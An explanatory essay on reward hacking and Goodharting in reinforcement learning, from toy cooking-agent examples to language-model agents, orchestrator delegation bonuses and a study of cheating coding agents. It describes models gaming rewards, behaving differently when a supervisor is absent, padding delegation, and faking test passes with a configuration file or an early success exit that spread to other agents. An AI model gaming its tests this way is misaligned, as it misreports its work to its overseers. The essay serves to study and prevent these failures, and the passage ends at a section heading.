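Early in training, almost anything that raises a team's bonuses also brings it closer to making soup. Untrained cooks waste most of an episode, so learning to fetch an onion and hand it over both earns bonuses and helps make soup. The two goals conflict once the cooks have little wasted time left, because extra handoffs then take time from other work, possibly cooking.

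*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier studies in which the proxy reward and the true reward rise together early in training, then the true reward suddenly collapses while the proxy keeps rising. The true reward is whatever the designer wants, which in the kitchen is close to the task reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "Goodharting" only for this rise and fall. An agent that exploits its reward from the start and never improves at the task is gaming the reward, but it isn't Goodharting in this sense.

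### Hackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when a proxy is safe to optimise, whatever route training takes. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some change of policy, from π to π′, raises the expected proxy return J₁ and lowers the expected true return J₂:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*. The onion loop provides an example with three policies:

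| Policy | Task return | Proxy return, bonus of 4 | Proxy return, bonus of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass one onion back and forth | 0 | 400 | 200 |
| Make ten soups | 200 | 320 | 260 |

With a bonus of 4, switching from cooking to the loop raises the proxy return by 80 and lowers the task return by 200, so the rewards are hackable. With a bonus of 2, no switch between these three policies raises one return and lowers the other. Switching from idling to the loop raises the proxy return and leaves the task return at zero, which the definition allows.

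The bonus of 2 is no longer safe if we add a fourth policy, in which the team tosses a coin before each episode and cooks on heads or stands idle on tails. Its average proxy return is 130 and its average task return is 100. Switching from this policy to the loop raises the proxy return to 200 and lowers the task return to zero.

Making the bonus smaller doesn't remove the problem. With a bonus of 0.01, the loop earns only 1 point, but a team that cooks in one episode out of 300 has a lower proxy return, even though it delivers some soup. Every positive handoff bonus is therefore hackable if we allow policies that cook with any probability, however small.

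Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result for tasks with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action. The set of policies must contain an *open set* (roughly, some policy plus every small change to its action probabilities). Two rewards can then be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Potential-based shaping meets the first condition because it leaves the ranking unchanged. A reward that gives every policy the same score is also safe, but agents can't learn anything from it.

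The theorem also holds for the set of policies whose proxy return is close to the best possible, and for the set of policies that almost always take the same action in each state. Designers therefore can't avoid this result by ignoring bad policies, even though training is unlikely to end with one.

For any finite list of policies that don't all behave identically, there is at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that chooses whether to clean each of three rooms, all worth 1 point to its owner. Rewarding it with 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom, and none for the kitchen, is unhackable. Rewarding it only for the attic is hackable, because the robot then scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 points to its owner. In this example,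 a designer can leave rooms out of the reward as long as their total worth is no more than that of any single room included.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It treats trivial and catastrophic losses alike, and it counts pairs of policies that would never arise in training. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward might rank clean plates above solving climate change, but this hardly matters because the robot is unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable reward could be exploited during training, but many such rewards may cause no trouble in practice.

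Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and proposes one based on correlation. It argues that a useful definition should exclude proxies that were unrelated to the goal from the start and set a threshold below which the true reward counts as bad.

### The turn at the boundary

Karwowski and colleagues explain why the true return tends to rise before it falls. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

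η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

A policy's expected return is the sum of η(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions, where η(s, a) is how often the policy reaches state s and takes action a. We can treat each policy as a point with these frequencies as its coordinates, and each reward function as the direction in which its return rises fastest. The possible points fill a *polytope*, a flat-sided shape like a polygon but usually with many more dimensions. Its corners are policies that never choose at random.

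In a simplified kitchen, two numbers describe a policy, the steps the team spends cooking and the steps it spends passing one onion back and forth. They can't add up to more than 400, so the possible policies fill a triangle. Each step of cooking adds 0.5 to the task return. With a handoff bonus of 4, each step of cooking adds 0.8 to the proxy return and each step of passing the onion adds 1.

Suppose an idle team always changes its behaviour in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. At first it does more of both activities, in the ratio 0.8 to 1, until it runs out of idle time and reaches the edge of the triangle. From there it can raise its proxy return only by replacing cooking with looping, so it follows the edge to the corner.

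| Point on the path | Steps cooking | Steps looping | Proxy return | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaching the edge | 178 | 222 | 364 | 89 |
| End | 0 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

The last 36 points of proxy return cost the team all 89 points of task return.

In general, if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true return. When the path reaches a boundary, it has to turn, and the new direction may or may not lower the true return. For example, with a handoff bonus of 2, the team reaches the boundary after dividing its time between cooking and looping, then turns towards more cooking and ends with ten soups.

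A real task has many boundaries, so the path may turn many times. Each turn points the path less directly towards the proxy, so the team gains less proxy return for the same amount of change, and a fall in the true return becomes more likely. Karwowski and colleagues therefore expect such a fall to be more likely with harder optimisation, and less likely when the angle between the rewards is small. The angle is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies identically.

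To estimate how common the effect is, the researchers generated thousands of small tasks of four kinds:

- square grids, from 2 by 2 to 14 by 14
- grids with a cliff that the agent could slip over
- tasks with up to 512 states and random transitions between them
- branching trees, in which half of the end points loop back to the start

For each task, the study drew a random true reward and a second random reward, then blended the two to make proxies at different distances from the true reward. It computed policies at increasing levels of optimisation for each proxy and recorded their true return. The experiments produced 30,400 data points in total. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return ended below its peak.

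That figure depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards, so it doesn't estimate the rate for rewards that people design. Skalse and colleagues mention a study in which Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Those proxies were meant to be faulty, so the rate is probably lower in ordinary reward design.

Karwowski and colleagues also found smaller drops in short-sighted agents, which discount later rewards heavily, but in the onion example discounting made the loop more attractive. The results probably differ because Karwowski and colleagues discounted the true reward as heavily as the proxy, whereas researchers using the kitchen task usually count every soup equally, however late it arrives.

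### Stopping early

If training passes through a good policy on its way to a bad one, the designer could stop it in time. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for doing this without knowing the true reward. The designer needs only an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop as soon as

gain in proxy return ÷ distance moved < sin(θ) × ‖R‖

where ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, leaving out any part that affects all policies equally. Below this level, at least one possible true reward within the angle θ would fall if training continued.

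With a bonus of 4, the angle in the simplified kitchen is about 51 degrees and the right-hand side is 1.0. The team gains 1.28 points of proxy return per unit of distance moving towards the edge but only 0.14 moving along it, so the rule stops training at the edge and saves the 89 points.

The rule can stop training too early when the proxy is better than the designer fears. With a bonus of 2, the angle is about 38 degrees and the threshold is 0.5. The gain along the edge is 0.11, which is below the threshold, so training again stops at the edge, with a task return of 113. If training had continued, the team would have reached 200.

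In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented the drop every time, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the task. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. The researchers therefore recommend early stopping mainly where avoiding Goodharting is essential.

The rule is difficult to use in a large task because the designer must estimate how often the policy takes each action in each state, and must also choose θ. Setting θ too high only makes training stop sooner than necessary, but setting it too low removes the guarantee. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a more expensive measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement, where one is available.

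### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The path across the polytope describes how training goes wrong, but a measure can fail for several reasons. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms, which it credits to David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim's post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* gives a simple model for most of them.

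In a *regressional* effect, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose a designer trains 50 teams that deliver five soups per episode on average, tests each in one episode, and keeps a team that delivered nine. If luck accounts for half the variance in scores, and both skill and luck follow a bell curve, that team will deliver about seven soups per episode in future, which is still above average. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest of the four effects to correct, since a designer who knows how noisy the measure is can adjust for it.

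An *extremal* effect occurs when optimisation pushes the measure beyond its observed range. Among ordinary teams, those that make 30 handoffs per episode may well serve more soup than those that make 10, but a team that makes 100 has no time left to cook. In an example from Manheim's post, taller people are generally better at basketball, but the tallest person on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the system can change abruptly outside the observed range.

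A *causal* effect arises when the measure and the goal are correlated but changing the measure does not change the goal. Successful cooks spend much of their time near the serving counter because they have soups to deliver. If the designer rewards them for standing there, they will stand there without any soup. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem with written answers. If informative answers tend to be long, a learned reward may be higher for longer answers, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

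An *adversarial* effect needs someone with a different goal. Suppose two companies' cooking agents share a kitchen, and its owner will keep whichever agent delivers more soups. Knowing this, one company trains its agent to take finished soups from the other's pot, so the number of deliveries no longer shows which agent is better at making soup. Gao, Schulman and Hilton use the term more broadly, for any policy that actively manipulates its proxy. They did not expect to see such manipulation in their experiments because 2022 models weren't capable enough.

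The damage from over-optimisation also depends on how often the measure is badly wrong. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which optimising too far is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law holds depends on the tail of the distribution of differences between measure and goal. A long tail, where very large differences are not especially rare, favours the harmful outcome. In the kitchen, a cap of 30 rewarded handoffs removes the largest differences by limiting how far the bonuses can exceed what a working team would receive.

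### Failures that need several agents

Regressional, extremal and causal effects can occur with a single optimiser. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, adds five failures that require at least two optimisers. Two of these can occur between agents that are not opponents, so they can affect a team with a shared goal.

*Accidental steering* happens when agents together push a system into a state that none of them would have reached alone. In one of Manheim's models, each agent i controls its own quantity xᵢ and sees only that. The shared goal improves as the total rises to a threshold T, then suddenly becomes much worse:

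goal = a + Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ ≤ T, and a − Σxᵢ if Σxᵢ > T

For example, suppose two suppliers share a counter with six spaces, and each learns that keeping three onions there helps the cook. One supplier doing this leaves three spaces free, but two fill the counter, so nobody can pass a dish. Manheim gives a real case from Amazon, where two simple pricing programs reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

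*Coordination failure* happens when agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. In Manheim's model, agents with limited funds bid for shares of a fixed resource, then use their remaining money to exploit it. Bidding can't increase the resource, so high bids waste money that could have benefited everyone. Two cooks who race each other to the only free pot also waste steps, even if they share every point they score.

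The remaining three failures involve an opponent. In *adversarial optimisation*, the opponent looks for situations the victim handles badly, like a chess program that chooses the openings its rival plays worst. In *input spoofing and filtering*, the opponent invents or hides information the victim learns from, for instance by posting false reviews. In *goal co-option*, the opponent gains control of the system the victim runs on or relies on, and might change the victim's reward directly.

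Cooks who share a single reward have no reason to do any of this to each other, but individual rewards can give them one. A cook who earns points only for its own deliveries might learn to keep finished soups out of its teammate's sight. Manheim's categories help in anticipating such cases, but he supports them with toy models and examples, mostly from human institutions, and this isn't evidence of how often trained teams fail in these ways.

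### Language models in gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning has the same effect on language models. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid tasks from 2017, into text. In some tasks, the agent receives an *observed reward* while a separate *hidden reward* measures what the designers wanted.

The Boat Race task resembles CoastRunners. The agent earns observed reward by crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and hidden reward by making progress around the track. In Absent Supervisor, the designers want the agent always to avoid a tile on a shortcut, but the observed reward penalises crossing it only when a supervisor is present.

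Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that scored better than the rest of the group. Before training, all four models scored near the minimum on both rewards, with no comparable gap between them. These are the approximate scores of the larger models afterwards:

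| Task | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race | 7 and 14 billion parameters | +22 | 0 |
| Absent Supervisor | 7 billion (two of three runs) | +25 | +10 |
| Absent Supervisor | 14 billion | +40 | +25 |

In Boat Race, the models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. Because funds were limited, the researchers stopped the 14-billion-parameter runs before training had fully converged, so those scores could still have changed.

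These results show a widening gap rather than the rise and fall that Karwowski and colleagues describe. In Absent Supervisor, training raised the largest model's hidden reward, but raised its observed reward more. Training also had mixed results on the two tasks where the rewards agreed. It worked well at every model size in a task about avoiding lava in an altered layout. In Island Navigation, however, the three smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode and avoided further per-step penalties. Only one run of the largest model came close to the maximum score.

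Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding habit at once, so they never tried the safe path or a full lap. A toy experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates why exploration matters. Behaviours that accompanied high reward became more common during training, but a behaviour that appeared in none of the available actions could not spread, however well it would have matched the reward.

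On some or all of the tasks, the researchers gave the models credit for individual steps, prompted them to explore, showed them ten previous steps instead of two, and rewarded them for varying their output. None of these remedies stopped the models from settling on the exploit. A stronger reward for variety made their output incoherent.

The Boat Race reward may partly explain why the trained models stepped back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a larger model tested without training on these tasks, completed laps and averaged 48.4 in hidden reward but only 24.1 in observed reward. The trained models earned +22 by stepping back and forth, so even a model that had tried a full lap would have gained little observed reward by switching to laps.

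### Training that favours reward-seeking

The back-and-forth habit earns reward only on that track, but a model that works out what its grader rewards can use that strategy in any task. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this *reward-seeking* and distinguishes it from reward hacking. The CoastRunners boat, for example, hacked its reward without any concept of reward. A model that decides not to cheat on a coding test because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

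Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL*, a post based on a simple mathematical model, proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it was rare at first. If this is right, adding more kinds of task would make narrow exploits less useful but could encourage a more general exploit.

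The evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that versions of one OpenAI model sided more with their grader the longer they had trained. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

### Several learners

Some of this theory applies directly to teams. If all the cooks share one proxy reward, we can treat the team as a single agent that chooses everyone's actions. The definition of hackability still applies and the guarantee behind the stopping rule still holds, because both compare pairs of policies. However, the frequencies become harder to estimate because there are more joint actions. With six actions each, two cooks have 36 joint actions in every state and four cooks have 1,296.

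The geometric account is harder to transfer because it assumes that any mixture of two available policies is also available. Suppose two cooks can both go clockwise around a ring or both go anticlockwise. A central controller could mix these policies by tossing one coin for both cooks, but cooks who each toss their own coin will choose opposite directions half the time and collide. Independent cooks therefore can't reach every point in the polytope. The points they can reach may form a non-convex set, where training can get stuck far from the best proxy return.

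When cooks have different rewards, each is trained to improve its own return rather than a shared proxy, while its teammates are also changing. Two changes that would each help alone can hurt when made together, as with the suppliers who fill the counter, so even the proxy return may fall. Manheim also warns that agents that train with copies of themselves can reinforce their own mistakes, because the feedback they learn from contains the same errors.

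More training can therefore hurt one team and help another. If a team has switched from cooking to a loop that earns more bonuses, its training should have stopped earlier. In Urgun and Gungor's experiment, by contrast, the teams that served one-onion soups would have earned more bonuses and made more soup by following the full recipe. Stopping their training sooner would not have produced a valid soup, but better exploration might have.

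## Rewards for delegation in teams of language models

Teams of language models can also get stuck for lack of exploration, or learn to collect bonuses that don't help with the task. The company Moonshot tried to prevent both problems when it trained its model Kimi K2.5 to delegate work. The model's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes the reward.

### An orchestrator with frozen subagents

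One language model, the orchestrator, receives a task. It can do the task itself or create subagents to work on subtasks at the same time. To make a table of facts about 30 companies, for example, the orchestrator could assign ten companies to each of three subagents and combine their results. On broad web searches of this kind, Moonshot found that delegation cut the time needed by a factor of up to 4.5. It also raised the F1 score, which falls if the answer omits correct items or includes wrong ones, from 72.8% to 79.0%.

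Only the orchestrator learns during this training. The subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their answers as outside information, much like search results. Moonshot chose this design partly because some subagents may fail even when the final answer is right, or succeed when it is wrong. Freezing the subagents also prevents them from learning to idle, as agents in games can when they share a reward. Any gaming learned in training must therefore come from the orchestrator's decisions.

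### Paying for delegation

Moonshot's reward has three terms:

reward = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The task reward, r_perf, measures the success and quality of the final answer. The other two terms are shaping rewards, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂.

The first term, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. Moonshot added it to prevent *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. An orchestrator with little practice will probably delegate badly, so at first it may earn more reward by working alone. If so, training reinforces working alone, and the orchestrator never learns to delegate well.

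Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) observed a similar collapse in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*. They trained a small orchestrator, ParaManager, to call other models and tools. When they started reinforcement learning without first training it on successful examples, it increasingly answered in a single turn without using its tools. They attribute this to the failure of most early tool calls, because the model had not learned the required format.

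Rewarding the creation of subagents causes a different problem, which Moonshot calls *spurious parallelism*. The orchestrator creates many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully. Moonshot describes this as reward hacking but doesn't report how often it happened. The second term, r_finish, is meant to prevent it by rewarding the orchestrator when subagents complete their subtasks.

### Could trivial subtasks earn the bonus?

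The orchestrator chooses the subtasks, so it could choose ones that subagents are sure to finish. For example, it might ask ten subagents to add two numbers, collect both bonuses and then answer the original question alone.

In this invented example, an orchestrator answers 60% of questions correctly when it works alone and 70% when it divides them well. It earns the full r_parallel of 1 for creating ten subagents, and r_finish is the share of subtasks that the subagents finish. The weights on r_parallel and r_finish both start at 0.3.

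| What the orchestrator does | r_parallel | r_finish | r_perf | Reward at first | Reward after fading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Hands out ten vague subtasks, then works alone | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Hands out ten trivial subtasks, then works alone | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Divides the question into ten real subtasks | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.18 | 0.70 |

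The finishing bonus widens the reward gap between real and vague subtasks from 0.10 to 0.25. But it also makes trivial subtasks the most rewarding choice, because real ones are harder to finish. Rewarding the finish rate can therefore discourage an orchestrator from delegating difficult work, which is often the work worth delegating.

Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, as game designers often do with event bonuses. In the example, real subtasks become the best choice once λ₂ falls below 0.25. Reducing the weights removes the incentive to hand out trivial subtasks, but the orchestrator still needs enough training afterwards to stop doing so. Moonshot does not report that its orchestrator assigned trivial subtasks to collect reward, so the problem described here is inferred from how the reward is defined.

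Another option is to cap the bonus. ParaManager receives its parallelism bonus if it averages at least 1.25 calls per round, and extra calls don't increase the bonus. Yuan and colleagues also reward it for staying within budgets for text length and tool use, so padding can lower its reward.

The reward used to train ParaManager can score a wrong answer higher than a correct one. It adds four terms worth up to 1 point each, for a correct answer, correct formatting, varied and parallel tool use, and efficiency. A wrong answer can therefore earn 3 points, while a correct one that uses few tools, one at a time, and goes far over budget earns only 2. Training with this reward still raised ParaManager's average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 63.4% to 70.5%, so the extra terms evidently didn't outweigh the reward for correct answers.

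### Counting critical steps

Moonshot also changed how it counts the steps an orchestrator uses. If it had limited total steps, delegating would have saved nothing, since ten steps by a subagent count the same as ten steps by the orchestrator. It instead limited *critical steps*, which measure how long the work takes when subagents run side by side:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps in the stage + steps of the slowest subagent in the stage)

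The sum covers all stages of the task. In each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool or starts a group of subagents. Suppose it takes one step to hand out 30 steps of work:

| How the orchestrator divides the work | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| One subagent does all 30 steps | 31 | 31 |
| Three subagents do 10 steps each | 31 | 11 |
| Three do 10 steps each, and seven idle ones take one step each | 38 | 11 |
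| One does 28 steps and two do one step each | 31 | 29 |

The seven idle subagents leave the count at 11, so creating them gains nothing under this measure. Dividing the work unevenly gains very little. With a limit of 15 critical steps, the orchestrator could finish this task only by dividing it well.

Moonshot also trained the orchestrator on tasks that are hard to finish within the limits if it works one step at a time, such as searching many independent sources. The prompts did not tell it to work in parallel. The limits can therefore still encourage delegation after the bonuses have faded, but unlike r_parallel, they do so only when delegation saves time.

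Counting critical steps doesn't penalise waste, however. The idle subagents use computing power, and r_parallel may still reward them early in training. An orchestrator could also lower the count by telling its subagents to stop too soon, and then only the task reward would show that the work was incomplete.

### How much each part contributes

During Moonshot's training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose steadily. This is consistent with the reward working as intended, but showing which parts were necessary would require *ablations*, experiments that remove one part at a time. Zhang, whose survey covers work up to May 2026, notes that Moonshot has not published enough detail about its ablations, data or training algorithm for others to reproduce the method. Moonshot also hasn't published the schedule on which the bonuses faded.

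Zhang describes r_parallel as a reward for speedup over working serially, but Moonshot calls it an "instantiation reward" and describes it as an incentive to create subagents. Under Moonshot's description, a model could earn the reward by creating idle subagents, which would earn nothing under a speedup reward. This explains why Moonshot needed a second term to discourage spurious parallelism.

Zhang cites only the scale of the next version, Kimi K2.6, which can use up to 300 subagents and 4,000 coordinated steps, compared with 100 and 1,500 for K2.5. Zhang doesn't say how Moonshot rewarded the newer orchestrator.

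### More parallel work does not always save more time

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each. The tasks included downloading sets of files, finding the causes of software failures and searching the web. All the orchestrators chose subagents from the same pool of models. They could not use tools or solve the tasks themselves, so they had to delegate, but they could run subagents one at a time.

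Gao and colleagues measured the average number of subagents running at once and the time saved over running the same work serially. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. They conclude that the structure of the work matters more than the number of subagents, since poor structure leaves subagents waiting or repeating each other's work.

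Kimi K2.5 also had the second-lowest average accuracy of the ten models, at 32.8%, while GPT-5.4 had the highest, at 50.5%. These results show that a designer shouldn't use the number of active subagents as a measure of good delegation. They don't establish whether Moonshot's bonuses taught Kimi to create too many subagents, because the models differ in many other ways and *SwarmBench* uses its own software rather than the system in which Moonshot trained Kimi.

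Yuan and colleagues compared parallel and serial work on mathematics problems. The parallel system, ParaManager, answered 82.3% correctly in an average of 529 seconds. A version that made its calls one at a time answered 76.5% correctly in 660 seconds. The parallel system used about 18% more text, and therefore more computation.

### Other ways to game a team reward

Zhang lists four other kinds of reward hacking in teams of language models:

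- **Free riding:** an agent contributes almost nothing but receives the same shared reward as its teammates.
- **Padded messages:** agents write longer messages because a judge gives partial credit for each one.
- **Needless tool calls:** agents call tools repeatedly because each successful call earns a reward.
- **Drifting judges:** a judge from the same model family as the agents changes along with them, until its scores are no longer informative.

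The evidence for these is uneven. Zhang writes that published work has reported all of them, along with spurious parallelism, and has directly measured at least two of the five, but doesn't identify which. The survey gives no rates for any of them.

In theory, shared rewards encourage free riding, and researchers have measured the related problem of lazy agents in games. For language models, Zhang cites Dr. MAS, which found that training several agents together can become unstable. This instability is a related problem, but it doesn't prove that any agent was free riding. SHARP, a proposed remedy, estimates each agent's contribution to the team's result, which is harder when the orchestrator keeps changing the team.

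Zhang reports padded messages in systems where models debate each other. The Debate-as-Reward method rewards agents for resolving the debate, which avoids rewarding length.

To discourage needless tool calls, two other methods reward a call only if the task then succeeds. Yuan and colleagues found that during training, ParaManager at first used more tools and wrote more text, then gradually reduced both. They interpret the early rise as exploration, but their training curves don't show how many of the calls were useless.

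Drifting judges are the hardest of these problems to fix. Using a judge from a different model family may help, but Zhang calls this brittle. CriticLean instead trains a judge against a program that checks mathematical proofs, so the judge's reward doesn't depend on another model's evaluation, but few tasks have such a reliable check.

An orchestrator may also give nearly all the work to one subagent that is slightly better than the rest. Before training, ParaManager sent most of its work to one of the three available models, but afterwards it sent about a third to each. This is only one system, but it shows that uneven delegation is not inevitable.

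### Hacks that spread between coding agents

An agent can pick up cheating from a teammate even if training does not teach it to cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that write and share programs.

They first created two agents that cheat. They trained small open models on synthetic documents describing ways to fool a testing program, then on ordinary instructions, and finally with reinforcement learning on 1,461 difficult programming problems, where the reward came mainly from passing the tests. An agent based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B learned to add a configuration file that makes failed tests appear as passes. Another, based on Gemma-3-12B, learned to end the testing process early with a success signal.

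The researchers then gave other models 163 new problems and let them see the cheating agents' work. These models received no further training, so their cheating was specification gaming rather than reward hacking in the strict sense. A submission counted as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the faulty tests and failed a stricter check. The researchers inspected 400 submissions that met this definition, and all were genuine hacks.

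In one experiment, each model saw ten of a cheating agent's solutions to other problems, with a note that they had passed. In another, the model and the cheating agent solved 12 problems side by side and recorded their programs and test results in a shared memory. These are the percentages of the models' submissions that were hacks:

| Model | Shared code, altered test report | Shared code, early exit | Shared memory, altered test report | Shared memory, early exit |
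|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 18.6 | 28.7 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7 | 19.1 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 15.6 | 16.0 | 19.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 12.1 | 11.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The altered test report usually spread more easily, perhaps because a configuration file looks like a normal part of a project. When the source agents' training left out either the synthetic documents or the reinforcement learning, no model's rate exceeded 2.1%.

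A low hacking rate on the first attempt did not always mean a low rate on later attempts. When GPT-5.5 failed a problem and could try again with the error messages, it hacked up to 29.5% of those problems, depending on which cheating agent's code it had seen. Llama-3.3-70B almost never copied hacks from shared code, but it produced hacks on 41% of problems when a cheating agent wrote its plans and revised them after each failure.

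Hacks could also persist after the original cheater had left. Hu and colleagues passed solutions along a chain of agents, each of which saw only the previous agent's passing work. Whether a rare hack spreads depends on

R = k × θ₁ / u₀

Here k is the number of earlier solutions each agent sees, θ₁ is the chance that it produces a hack after seeing exactly one hack, and u₀ is its chance of passing after seeing no hacks. If each agent sees five solutions, with θ₁ = 0.2 and u₀ = 0.5, then R = 2, and the share of hacks roughly doubles at each step while it is small. If R is below 1, rare hacks die out.

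For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, R was an estimated 3.4 when the hacked code had comments justifying the trick, but below 1 when it did not. These comments became more common and more persuasive along the chain. Agents that solve more problems honestly dilute the hacks. The researchers simulated this by adding correct solutions to the shared pool, and hacks declined once these solutions made up about half of the candidates.

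### Delegating to the agent that cheats

A cheating agent can also distort delegation. Hu and colleagues asked orchestrators to assign each problem to one of four coding agents, based on the agents' past work and test results. Several orchestrators chose the cheating agent more often than an honest version of the same model. The orchestrators relied on a pass rate that the agent had inflated, though they themselves did not cheat.

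The damage was smaller when a model combined four agents' solutions into one and at least one honest solution had passed the tests. In that case, fewer than 1% of the final programs were hacks. When only the cheating agent's solution had passed, the rate reached 42.7% for Claude Opus 4.7.

The researchers tested two remedies in teams where a cheating agent planned and another model wrote the code. Asking the coder to review its own work reduced hacking for every model, but most still produced some hacks. A separate reviewer blocked most hacks, and several reviewers stopped all or nearly all of them when the team could revise rejected work. However, most reviewers accepted more hacks when told that the code had passed its tests, and the strictest ones rejected some genuine solutions.

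An imperfect reviewer can stop hacks from spreading. Adding a reviewer multiplies R by the ratio of its acceptance rate for hacks to its acceptance rate for other passing work. If R is 3.4 without a reviewer, rare hacks die out when the reviewer accepts them less than 29% as often as other passing work. This assumes that the reviewer's decisions don't depend on how many hacks the coder has seen. The researchers did not test reviewers in the chains.

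## Testing a reward before training

In most of the experiments so far, the fault in a reward became apparent only after a team had trained on it. A designer can find some faults before training, with pencil and paper or a few seconds of simulation.

### Searching for loops

Agents can exploit a bonus if they can return to an earlier state and earn it again. To find such loops, a designer can draw a map of the task's states, write the shaping reward beside each move, and add up the rewards around every loop. Any loop whose rewards total more than zero without completing the task is worth checking.

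The onion loop needs only four states. Cook A supplies the onions, cook B has the pots, and the team earns 4 points whenever one cook picks up an onion that the other put down.

| State | Move | Next state | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A holds the onion | A lays it on the counter | 2 | 0 |
| 2. A's onion is on the counter | B picks it up | 3 | +4 |
| 3. B holds the onion | B lays it on the counter | 4 | 0 |
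| 4. B's onion is on the counter | A picks it up | 1 | +4 |

The full loop earns 8 points in four steps, or 2 per step. Cooking earned only 0.8 points per step in the original example, including the reward for soup. If the designer subtracts 8 points whenever the onion returns to A, the last move earns −4 and the loop sums to zero.

Without discounting, if the shaping reward sums to zero around every loop and the agents can get from any state to any other, the shaping must be potential-based. On larger maps, the Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm can find a positive loop without listing every loop.

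A loop with a positive sum isn't necessarily the best policy, because cooks who make soup properly also return the kitchen to an earlier state and collect bonuses on the way. The designer still has to compare the total reward per step from the loop with that from making soup.

Discounting can cause false alarms. Suppose the potential is −10 in all four states and γ is 0.99. Every move then earns 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1, so every loop has a positive sum, but the team would earn just as much by standing still. Comparing the loop's discounted reward with the reward for waiting in the same state for the same time avoids these false alarms.

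The search also depends on how the designer maps the states. If the cooks keep passing new onions from the dispenser, the number of onions on the far side keeps rising and the kitchen never returns to the same state. To find this loop, the designer would have to treat those states as one. A full kitchen has too many states to map without simplifying, and each simplification can hide a loop.

A loop search would have found the one-onion soup if its map had included starting the pot early, because making that soup earns 11 points in bonuses and leaves the kitchen as it was. Even with a complete map, it would have missed the upside-down Lego brick, because the robot had to flip the brick only once.

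### Scoring exploit policies

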